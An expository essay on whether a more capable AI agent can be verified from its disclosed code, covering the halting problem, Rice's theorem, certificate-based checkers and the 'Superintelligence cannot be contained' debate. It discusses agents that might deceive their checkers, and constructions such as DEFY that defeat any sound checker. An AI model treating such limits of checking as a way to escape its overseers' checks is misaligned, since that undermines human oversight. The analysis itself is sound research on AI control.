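# Can a more capable program be verified from its code? Undecidability, Vinge's principle and proof-carrying designs

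## What does it mean to verify a program from its code?

Program verification is the branch of computer science concerned with establishing from a program's code what the program will and will not do. A tester runs the program on some inputs and checks the results, whereas verification aims at a conclusion about every input and every moment of the run. Most work in the field concerns ordinary software, but the same question arises for artificial agents that cannot be assumed to behave well.

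Suppose a more capable agent proposes a bargain, or requests access to a computer network, and assures the other side that it is harmless. The other side has little reason to trust this assurance, so the agent hands over its complete code. The recipient may read the code, copy it and run it on a separate machine for as long as it likes. What can the recipient learn about the agent this way?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a study of the dangers of interactions among many AI agents, gives a reason for wanting such a scheme. Agents that can persuade, deceive and hide their activities "may garner little trust" from people or from one another. Monitoring and reputation help, but they cover only what an agent has already done. The study therefore proposes mutual transparency as one basis for trust, since an agent could in principle read or simulate another's code to help predict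 what the other will do.

The scenario makes two assumptions that favor the recipient. The first is full disclosure, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a paper on cooperation between machine-learning agents, calls "often unrealistic". The second is that the disclosed code is the code that actually runs. Participants in a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *How could AIs see each other's source code*, doubt that this is easy to establish, because what a physical machine is executing is an empirical fact. One commenter adds that good evidence that the machine runs a certain program would still not show that it runs nothing else. If both assumptions hold and the recipient still cannot tell whether the agent is safe, the reason is not missing information. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a setting of this kind and describes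 the remaining obstruction as "computational, not informational".

### A program that must never perform BAD

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine follows step by step. Its input is the data it works on, such as a number, a document or a question. A program may behave differently on different inputs, and it may run forever, as a web server is meant to.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. "Be harmless" is too vague to be a specification, but "Never delete a file outside this folder" comes much closer. A checker is any person, program or procedure that judges another program from its code.

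The simplest useful specification comes from Pérez-Acle's paper, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a checker must decide whether each may run. The specification is that a program never performs BAD, a forbidden operation in the programming language. BAD represents opening a safe in the paper, but it could equally represent transferring money or copying the agent to another computer. The example deliberately leaves out the hard question of what counts as harm by stipulating the forbidden operation, so the checker only has to find out whether it will ever happen. Pérez-Acle considers only the run on a single input, the number 0, and the problem is already hard there. An agent that discloses its own code is a program, so the example applies to it too.

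"Never performs BAD" is a semantic property, which means that it depends only on what a program does and not on how its text is written. A program that prints 4 and one that prints the result of 2 + 2 behave the same way, so they share all their semantic properties, even though only the second contains a plus sign. In Pérez-Acle's definition, behaviour consists of the program's outward actions, in order, and any final answer. It does not include internal steps or running time.

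A textual property of a program, such as whether a command appears in its code, is easily confused with the semantic property that matters, which is whether the program ever performs that command. A program with the instruction "if 1 = 2, perform BAD; otherwise print 4" contains the word BAD but never performs BAD. Conversely, in many real programming languages, a program can assemble a forbidden command at run time from harmless-looking pieces, so a search of the text doesn't find it.

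### What a checker can guarantee

A checker is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification. In Pérez-Acle's toy language, a program can perform BAD only by using one dedicated instruction, so a checker that rejects every program containing that instruction is sound. A checker is complete if it approves every program that meets the specification, so a checker that approves all programs is complete but useless.

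Either property is easy to achieve without the other. The text-searching checker is sound, but it rejects the harmless "if 1 = 2" program, and a checker like this can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle applied an equally crude rule, which approves a machine only if BAD appears nowhere in it, to every possible machine of a very simple kind. The rule never approved an unsafe machine, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five.

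The lecture slides *Program Analysis* use the two words in the same way, and add that analyses are generally unsound, incomplete, or both. However, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses the terms in its advice on choosing analysis tools, where a complete tool finds all violations and a sound one raises no false alarms.

Missed violations can cause catastrophes and false alarms in principle do not, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The article adds that in practice false alarms "can be almost as bad". The SEI says this is because people who receive too many of them soon ignore the tool. The Linux operating system's eBPF checker, as Pérez-Acle describes it, admits only those extensions to the system's core that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, so some safe extensions trigger false alarms. When an agent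 may be trying to deceive its checker, soundness matters more than avoiding false alarms, since a mistaken approval is what such an agent would want.

Unlike "sound" and "complete", which describe checkers, "decidable" and "confirmable" describe the questions that checkers are used to answer. A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. For example, whether a program performs BAD within its first hundred steps is decidable, because we can run it for a hundred steps and check.

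A class of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The programs that perform BAD at some point form such a class, because we can run a program and wait for BAD to happen. If it happens at step nine billion, we can then correctly answer yes. If it never happens, we wait forever, and no amount of waiting justifies a no. Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. A class is decidable only if some such procedure is certain to stop on every program, however slowly it works.

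A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a checker can test mechanically. For the claim that a program performs BAD, the number of the step at which it does so is a certificate: the checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether BAD occurs. In symbols, let V be a testing procedure that takes a program p and a proposed certificate c, always stops, and outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The class of programs that V can certify is then

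{ p : V(p, c) = 1 for some c }.

V must stop on every c, although a search for a c that works may never stop. Pérez-Acle shows that the classes with certificates in this sense are exactly the confirmable ones. Every safe program could therefore come with evidence of its safety if and only if "never performs BAD" is confirmable. A step number can't serve as that evidence, because reaching a given step without performing BAD doesn't rule out performing it later.

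A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) combines a computer language for writing specifications and proofs in full detail with a small program, the kernel, that checks every step. Once the kernel accepts a proof about a program, the conclusion holds for every input the program could receive, not just the ones somebody tested.

A demonstration on Lean's website uses a small web service that should answer requests for two addresses and no others. One short theorem covers the infinitely many addresses a visitor might type: if the service's table holds a reply for an address, that address is one of the two. Amazon uses Lean on a larger scale to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Proof-carrying code applies this idea to software from unknown sources by delivering each program with a proof that it meets the recipient's specification.

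### What counts as the code of an AI system

Readable examples of a few lines give a misleading picture of what an AI agent would hand over. A current language model consists of a short program and a very large collection of learned numbers. *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* describes a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind many chatbots. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the program as a single file in February 2026, calling it "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency".

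A large commercial model also has billions of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted bit by bit. Nearly everything that distinguishes a capable model from a useless one lies in these weights, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* treats access to them as the machine-learning counterpart of access to source code. A checker with only the short program would know almost nothing about the model's behaviour. If it also had the weights, it could reproduce the model's calculations on any input, but it would find no line among them that reads "perform BAD".

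An agent has a further layer, a loop that lets the model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The loop program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a command, the loop program runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of rounds.

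Full disclosure for such an agent would include the loop program, the weights, the standing instructions and the tool list. If BAD were a particular command, a proof that the agent never issues it would have to hold for anything the tools might return, because every file or web page they return becomes part of the model's next input. Some of the tools are also outside the agent's code, and Bolin mentions that external tool servers can change the tools they provide in the middle of a conversation.

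Models also generate their words partly at random. A checker can account for this by treating the random draws as one more input and requiring that no sequence of draws leads to BAD. Pérez-Acle handles randomness similarly, by considering every program that the assistant could produce with more than zero probability.

### Three different obstacles

A recipient who has an agent's complete code might still fail to establish that the agent is safe, for any of three reasons. Discussions often blur these reasons, although they have different causes and need different remedies.

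*No general method exists.* No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. More time or a faster computer doesn't help. But the limit applies to methods that must work for all programs, and a particular program may still be easy to judge. Pérez-Acle gives the example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which clearly never perform BAD.

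*A method exists but can take too long.* A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input can be in only finitely many states. A checker can run it until it either performs BAD or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat the same states forever. This always works in principle, but the checker may have to go through as many as 2^m states for a machine with m bits of memory. With just 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle writes that "finite does not mean feasible". Better hardware and cleverer methods do help here, at least with some programs.

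*The program is smarter than its checker.* This obstacle depends on the checker as well as the program. Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that one cannot in general predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than oneself. This limits safety checks less than it may seem to, because they do not always require exact predictions. A beginner at chess cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, but may be able to tell from its code that it can only print moves.

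So a brilliant program can be easy to verify, and a program of a few lines with no intelligence can be very hard to verify. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion confuses uncomputability with practical difficulty. The commenter worries that interpreting a sufficiently complex model is "not computable", then wonders whether a machine powerful enough to interpret a superintelligent agent could exist, as a brain scanner might for a human. No machine, however powerful, could perform an uncomputable task in general. If a more powerful machine would be enough, the task is computable, and the difficulty is the amount of computation it needs or the weakness of the checker.

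## Why can no method judge every program?

No general method can tell from a program's code whether the program will ever perform BAD. The proof starts from the halting problem, which has nothing to do with harm, and the same impossibility holds for almost any other question about what programs do.

### The halting problem

A proof that no method exists needs a definition of "method". In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) based his definition on what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. The person can tell only finitely many symbols apart, sees a limited number of them at a time, and is always in one of finitely many "states of mind". Turing described an abstract machine with the same limits and argued that it can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules.

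Turing conceded that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The evidence has grown since, because very different systems turn out to compute exactly the same things. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) lists Python, C, Java and the game Minecraft among them. A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time could compute more, but nobody knows how to build one. "No method" therefore means no program in any of these systems.

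Turing's machines were meant to print endless sequences of digits, and he originally proved that no general process recognises the ones that keep printing digits forever. The halting problem is a simpler version of the same idea.

A program is a finite text, so one program can take another program's text as its input, or even its own. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker for halting, called HALTS. For every program p and input x, HALTS(p, x) stops and answers yes if p stops on x, and no if p runs forever. We can then write a program that contains HALTS as a part:

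```
CONTRARY(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = yes: loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

CONTRARY uses HALTS to find out whether p would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When CONTRARY is given its own text, HALTS has to answer whether that run will stop. If HALTS answers yes, CONTRARY loops forever, and if it answers no, CONTRARY stops. Either way HALTS is wrong, though it was supposed to be right about every program. Everything else in CONTRARY is easy to write, so HALTS cannot exist.

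Bédard pictures the argument as a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each cell records what the program does with that input. CONTRARY reverses the entries on the diagonal, so its row would have to differ from every row in the table, including its own. Georg Cantor had used the same method to show that nobody can list all the real numbers. All programs can be listed, but no program can fill in the whole table.

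The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs. The proof does not produce a program whose halting is forever unknowable. A version of CONTRARY built around a particular faulty checker defeats that checker, but another checker may judge it correctly. Turing made a similar point about his own problem. He thought it might be possible to work out any given number of the answers, but that after enough of them "an essentially new method is necessary" to get more.

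If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. No procedure can confirm that a program never stops for every program where this is true. If one could, we could alternate between steps of that procedure and steps of the program itself. One of the two would have to finish, which would tell us whether the program stops. We would then have built HALTS, which is impossible.

### From halting to BAD

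Take any program T and any input x, and write both into the following program:

```
TRAP:
    run T on input x inside a simulation
    perform BAD
```

The simulation prevents T's actions from having any outside effect, so BAD can only come from the last line. TRAP reaches that line if and only if T stops on x, so TRAP is unsafe in exactly those cases.

Suppose a checker could correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever performs BAD. To find out whether T stops on x, we would write the corresponding TRAP and submit it to the checker without running it. Since this would solve the halting problem, no such checker exists. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this construction to superintelligent AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, with a command that harms humans in place of BAD.

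This kind of argument is called a reduction. It translates every case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of the new problem, so a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one.

The same reduction shows that, whatever kind of certificate a checker accepts, either some safe programs have none or some unsafe programs have one. TRAP is safe exactly when T never stops on x. If all safe programs and no unsafe ones had certificates, we could therefore confirm that a program never stops whenever that is true, and no method can do this.

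### Rice's theorem

The reduction did not depend on what BAD is. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stating it for the sets of numbers that programs can list. Bédard gives a form closer to ordinary programming.

Write φ_p for the function that program p computes. Its value φ_p(n) is p's answer on input n, and it has no value at n if p never stops there. Let S be any set of programs that meets two conditions:

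- If φ_p = φ_q, then p and q are either both in S or both outside it.
- At least one program is in S and at least one is outside it.

Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for every program p, whether p has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. For example, no program can always tell whether another program adds 1 to whatever number it receives.

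To prove the theorem, suppose that a program DECIDE does the job for some such S. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and consider the case where LOOP is outside S. By the second condition some program K is in S. For any program T and input x, write:

```
MIX(n):
    run T on input x and ignore the result
    run K on n and return its answer
```

If T stops on x, MIX goes on to compute exactly what K computes, so MIX is in S. If T never stops on x, MIX never gets past its first line. It then computes the same as LOOP, which is nothing at all, so it is outside S. Running DECIDE on MIX would thus tell us whether T stops on x, which no program can do in general. If LOOP is in S instead, we choose a K outside S and swap the two answers. ∎

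TRAP is the case in which K simply performs BAD. Rice's theorem strictly concerns the answers a program computes, not actions like BAD that it takes while running. Pérez-Acle extends the argument to whole sequences of visible actions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice said the result rules out any general method for getting "any information" about what a program computes. Readers can easily take this too far, because both the theorem and its proof have limits.

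The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word BAD appears, because they fail the first condition. Running time fails it too. Adding a deadline to a rule generally makes it decidable, although the check may be very slow.

Restricting the programs can also help, for instance to those that only load a number and return it. "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", Rice wrote. But the restriction has to be the right one. An obvious idea is to allow only a language in which every program stops, since that removes the halting problem. Rice showed that the theorem survives this restriction, and Pérez-Acle gives a simple example of why:

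```
COUNT(n):
    run T on input x for n steps
    return 1 if T has stopped by then, otherwise 0
```

COUNT stops on every input, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when T never stops on x. No procedure can therefore decide, for all such programs, whether they always return 0. A checker can find out what such a program does on one input by running it to the end, but it can't do this for infinitely many inputs, as it would need to for a program that must handle any input it receives.

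The theorem also assumes a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program, and a checker that may say "don't know" escapes it. Pérez-Acle works out what such a checker can promise. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the part of P that the checker is obliged to admit. The checker needs a set A for which membership is decidable and

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The checker then admits exactly the programs in A. Whether such an A exists depends on which programs the checker has to admit under O. If the only programs it has to admit are those of one recognisable form, and all of those are safe, A can be the set of programs of that form. If it has to admit every safe program, A must equal P, which brings back the original problem.

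Methods that abstain unless the evidence is conclusive can still judge nearly all ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and such methods settled the safety of 98.2% of them without a mistake. These programs are tiny, though, and nobody wrote them to defeat a checker.

A checker that uses randomness cannot judge every program either. Suppose that a checker flips coins and, for every program, has at least a two-thirds probability of stopping with the right answer. An ordinary program, which flips no coins, could simulate the checker on longer and longer sequences of coin flips and add up the probability of each answer. Only the right answer's total can exceed one half, and it eventually will, so the ordinary program could stop at that point and give that answer. It would then judge every program correctly, which no ordinary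 program can do.

### Which rules can evidence confirm?

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs, but it does not distinguish among these properties. Pérez-Acle makes a finer distinction by asking, for each of three rules, whether the class of programs that break it is confirmable and whether the class that keep it is.

The first rule is that the program must never perform BAD. The second is confidentiality. The program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and must publish the same sequence of values in either case, though the timing may differ. The third is responsiveness. The program must eventually give a valid answer on every input, but it has no deadline.

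| Rule | Can we confirm every violation? | Can we confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform BAD | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

TRAP explains the top row, and each "No" below it has a separate reduction. In every case, Pérez-Acle builds a program that belongs to the class exactly when T never stops on x. A method that could confirm every program in the class could therefore confirm every run that never stops.

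For the property of keeping a secret, the program simulates T on x and publishes the secret if the simulation stops. If the simulation never stops, the program publishes nothing and the secret is safe.

A program can leak a secret through whether it publishes anything. If the secret is 0, the program publishes a 0 in its report. If the secret is 1, it first simulates T on x and publishes a 0 only if the simulation stops. If the simulation never stops, the report for secret 0 contains a value and the report for secret 1 stays empty forever, which reveals the secret. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when the two reports begin with different values. But when one report is merely shorter than the other, an observer can't tell whether the shorter one is finished or just slow.

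*Answering every request.* On input n, the program simulates T on x for n steps. It answers 0 if T is still running and loops forever if T has stopped. If T never stops, every request gets an answer. If T stops at step one million, only the first million requests get answers.

The program ignores its input, simulates T on x and answers once the simulation stops. If the simulation never stops, the program never answers.

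Confidentiality and responsiveness are harder to check than safety. A program is safe if, for every number of steps t, it has not performed BAD within t steps. It is responsive if, for every input n, there is some t such that it answers n within t steps. Checking safety takes one search, with no time limit, for a step at which BAD occurs, while checking responsiveness takes a separate search for each of infinitely many inputs. An imaginary device that answered every halting question correctly would let a checker decide safety, but Pérez-Acle shows that it would not be enough for confidentiality or responsiveness.

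Pérez-Acle traces every entry in the table to one condition. A finite record lists the first few visible actions of a program on finitely many inputs. A class of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list a set of finite records such that a program is in the class exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them. Rice conjectured a version of this for sets of numbers in 1953, and it is now part of the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

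A class can fail this condition in two ways. A program may be able to leave the class by doing something more, as when a program that has been safe so far performs BAD. Or membership may depend on infinitely many inputs, as it does for the class of programs that answer every request, so no finite record can prove it. The class of programs that perform BAD meets the condition, because a record that ends in BAD proves that the program belongs, whatever it does afterwards.

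Every non-trivial rule about visible behaviour therefore has at least one verdict, compliant or violating, that evidence cannot always confirm. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible must receive one of the two verdicts. Evidence cannot confirm that verdict, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require a visible act from the program, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can confirm compliance with such a rule. But the advice helps only where the visible act is what matters, because a program can publish its statement and then perform BAD.

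### The Goldbach program

CONTRARY and TRAP may look like tricks that no honest programmer would write. Pérez-Acle also gives an example with no self-reference and no simulated program inside it:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is not the sum of two primes: perform BAD
    n = n + 2
```

Testing whether a given n is the sum of two primes is simple, because there are only finitely many pairs to try. The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on, and performs BAD only if it reaches an even number with no such pair. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

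Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. In September 2026 the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors each, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The full conjecture was still unproved in early December, when Karazoupis (2026) used it in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* to show how a formal proof can mislead its readers.

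Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, and it never performed BAD. As a control, Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and that program performed BAD at step 1,001.

Any programmer can read the Goldbach program and see exactly what it does at each step. Even so, a sound checker that works from evidence has to withhold approval until someone proves the conjecture, because showing that the program is safe would itself prove the conjecture. The program is not in itself an example of undecidability, since it is either safe or unsafe, and a proof of the conjecture would certify that it is safe.

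### Every sound checker misses a safe program

Mathematicians may one day prove the Goldbach program safe, but any sound checker that relies on certificates will still miss at least one safe program. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing a missed program for each such checker.

Let V be the checker's testing procedure, which outputs 1 when it accepts c as a certificate that program p is safe. The missed program contains a copy of V:

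```
DEFY:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, 3, ...
        if V(DEFY, c) = 1: perform BAD
```

DEFY has to pass its own text to V. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it can, because programs in any general-purpose language can obtain their own code. DEFY then searches through all possible certificates for one that shows DEFY to be safe, and performs BAD if it finds one.

Suppose V accepts some certificate for DEFY. DEFY will eventually find that certificate and perform BAD, so V has approved an unsafe program and is not sound. If V is sound, it therefore accepts no certificate for DEFY. The search then never succeeds and DEFY never performs BAD, so DEFY is a safe program that V can never approve.

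DEFY consists of V and a fixed amount of additional code, so it is longer than V by a constant number of bits. This is what Pérez-Acle means by saying that a sound checker misses a safe program of about its own size. For small checkers, the constant makes up much of DEFY's length. Pérez-Acle built the missed program for each of four simple checkers, including one that approves programs whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the additional code was more than 900. None of the four approved the program written against it, and none of those programs performed BAD in 100,000 steps.

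Adding DEFY to the checker's list of approved programs doesn't solve the problem, because the new checker is also sound and the same recipe produces a new program that it misses. No finite number of such additions is enough. If a sound checker missed only finitely many safe programs, we could add them all to its list and get a sound checker that confirms every safe program, which TRAP showed to be impossible.

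The result covers checkers that accept mathematical proofs, including proofs written in Lean, since a proof is one kind of certificate. If a proof system never proves a false statement about safety, then the DEFY program built from it is safe, but the system cannot prove it. Bédard reaches a similar conclusion directly from the halting problem. Suppose a reliable proof system could prove every true statement of the form "T never stops on x". We could then run T on x while searching for such a proof, and one of the two would always end, which would solve the halting problem.

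We can still conclude that DEFY is safe because we assumed that the checker is sound. A second proof system that takes the first system's soundness as an axiom can prove the same thing and approve the first system's DEFY. But if the second system is also sound, it fails to approve its own version of DEFY, which is also safe.

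## Does the impossibility apply to one particular AI system?

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out any method that judges all programs correctly, but the recipient of a disclosed agent has only one program to judge. In a 2016 preprint, published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the impossibility also applies to this case when the program is a superintelligence, an agent that far surpasses the best human minds.

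### The case against containment

The argument generously assumes that people can already state, in a precise programming language, everything that would keep humans from harm. A procedure Harm(R, D) must then decide whether program R harms humans when it runs on input D, which describes the state of the world. Control(R, D) must allow the run if it is harmless and block it otherwise. The reduction behind TRAP shows that no procedure computes Harm for every R and every D.

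Applying a result about "every R" to a superintelligence requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any program on any input, since both it and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. Predicting such a program would then be at least as hard as the halting problem, so they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

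Their reduction uses a single fixed program, HALTHARM. It works like TRAP, except that it takes T and x as input instead of having them written into its code.

No procedure can determine, for every T and x, whether HALTHARM will perform BAD. Undecidability can therefore apply to a single program, as long as its input varies.

But the recipient of a disclosed agent may only want to know whether it performs BAD on at least one input. This is easy to answer for HALTHARM, which performs BAD whenever T stops, so the recipient should reject it.

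The same holds for any program whose behaviour is undecidable in this way. If a program never performs BAD, a procedure that always answers "no" predicts it correctly on every input. So the prediction problem can be undecidable only for a program that performs BAD on some inputs, and a recipient who demands safety on all inputs would want to reject that program anyway. The recipient may still struggle to find out whether a program ever performs BAD, but that is a single question about a single program, and the theorem does not show that the question has no answer or that the answer cannot be proved.

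Control is a more ambitious goal because it requires blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that blocks every harmful run along with some harmless ones.

The ability to simulate any program also does not alone make a system impossible to verify. A calculator might run any program its user types in and show the result on a screen. If it has no instruction for BAD outside the simulation, a reader can see from its code that it never performs BAD. The difficulty arises only when the result of an arbitrary computation can trigger BAD.

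### Can engineers choose programs they can check?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the mathematics of the 2021 article but rejects the way many popular summaries presented it, as a proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. It argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

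CSER adds that engineers choose what to build. They can write code that is easier to verify, and they could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Solving the problems people care about does not obviously require running every possible program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and nobody concludes from this ability that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

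Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply in their preprint. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, and give train scheduling as an example. They think such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and work on problems such as epidemics and climate change.

This objection confuses limiting a program's actions with limiting its computations. The calculator has no limit on what it computes, but it can take very few actions. A system that fights epidemics would need more actions, and each one makes a useful specification harder to write and to prove. Current practice also supports the pessimists. Software-writing agents such as Codex run commands that the model composes as it works, so they execute more or less arbitrary subroutines. Engineers could avoid this, but doing so would make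 the agents somewhat less useful.

CSER's reply rebuts an argument that predicting AI systems is impossible in principle. CSER does not claim that prediction will be easy, and it warns that complex programs can still have unintended consequences.

### Are "contained" and "moral" semantic properties?

Fox (2024) raises another objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem may not apply to the qualities people want from an AI. Fox calls any set of machines a trait, and the theorem covers only semantic traits.

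Containment may not be a semantic property. Suppose two programs give the same answers to every question, but one of them briefly writes a secret code into its memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret. Under Fox's definition, a contained machine must neither output classified information nor leak it while computing, so only the program that never writes the code is contained.

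Whether a program is moral may also depend on how quickly it answers. Fox imagines an autonomous bus that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff and two kinds of collision. A correct decision that comes too late doesn't help the passengers. If a moral machine must decide within some time limit, morality is not a semantic trait, because any program has slower versions that compute the same function. Fox suspects that intelligence also requires reasonable speed, and therefore disputes the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to recognise a superintelligence.

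Fox also shows that a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. Adding one unsafe program to the set of all safe programs gives a set that is not semantic, because other programs that behave like the added one remain outside it. But a checker that could decide membership in this set could also decide safety, by treating the added program as an exception.

Containment seems undecidable even under Fox's definition. A version of TRAP that publishes a classified document instead of performing BAD is contained exactly when T never stops on x, provided that storing the document and running the simulation do not themselves count as leaks. Requiring the program to decide quickly does not help either if it must handle inputs of unlimited length. A variant of COUNT can simulate one step of T for each symbol of its input and act immorally if T has stopped. This variant always decides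 quickly, but it is moral exactly when T never stops.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these questions by itself, but the main theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues uses a direct reduction and does not need Rice's theorem. A condition on a program's text makes checking easier only if it rules out the bad behaviour or at least narrows down where it can occur. For example, checking becomes easier if the program must contain no instruction for BAD, but not if it must merely begin with a safety notice.

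### The Busy Beaver machines

If the impossibility concerns only methods that work for all programs, people should be able to settle difficult programs one at a time. The Busy Beaver problem is an unusually thorough test of this. It concerns Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table with an entry for each state and symbol. The problem is to find S(n), the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops.

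No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it never stops. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape.

Alfonseca and colleagues used these machines to illustrate how hard containment would be. In 2016 nobody knew S(5), and people believed that about 40 remaining five-state machines would run forever but could not prove it. Their preprint suggests that a superintelligent machine, with any number of states, would be harder to inspect than these tiny ones.

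*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has settled the question for those machines by proving that S(5) = 47,176,870. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but skipping redundant variants reduced the number to 181,385,789. The proof settles whether each of these stops, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked all of it. A simple checker can now decide whether any five-state machine stops when started on a blank tape. It runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps, and if the machine has not stopped by then, it never will.

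No universal method exists for telling whether a machine stops, so Blanchard and colleagues ran the machines through a series of programs called deciders. A decider may conclude that a machine stops, conclude that it runs forever, or give no answer. Deciders are sound because their conclusions are always correct, and incomplete because they can leave some machines undecided.

Most of the deciders try to prove that a machine never stops by finding a set of situations that it starts in and cannot leave, none of which makes it stop. For example, a program might start at 0, repeatedly add 2, and stop only if it reaches an odd number. We can tell without running it that it never stops, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and no even number makes the program stop. A decider looks for a set like the even numbers among the possible contents of a machine's tape.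 The set may include situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe.

Deciders could not settle 13 of the machines, so people had to write a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one by one. The Rocq proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

The result supports CSER's distinction. The halting problem is undecidable, yet people settled all of these particular cases. About 40 machines were still unsolved in 2016, but their difficulty was not evidence that a solution was impossible. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this value of S(5).

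The S(5) result is less encouraging about the effort required. Serious attempts to determine S(5) began in 1983. The collaboration that succeeded started in 2022 and involved hundreds of people, even though each machine's complete instructions fit on one line.

Six states are already too many for current methods. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists S(6) as unsolved, and one obstacle is Antihydra, a machine discovered in 2024. Finding out whether Antihydra stops requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which is about what happens when one repeats a simple arithmetical rule. Some machines that do stop run for too long to simulate. The current six-state record holder runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 alone is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

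Antihydra also counts against the remark in CSER's reply that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody has shown that Antihydra's outcome is unpredictable in principle, but it is at least very hard to predict. Nobody designed it to be hard to predict; it was found among the possible six-state machines.

### A machine that waited for the Riemann hypothesis

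Whether a checker can approve a program can also change without any change in the program's code. The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, is a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 744-state Turing machine that stops if and only if the hypothesis is false. If we replace its final stop with BAD, we get a counterpart of the Goldbach program. No sound checker could approve this new program until somebody proved the hypothesis.

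On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The communities confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independently written proof checkers accepted it. We therefore know that the 744-state machine runs forever.

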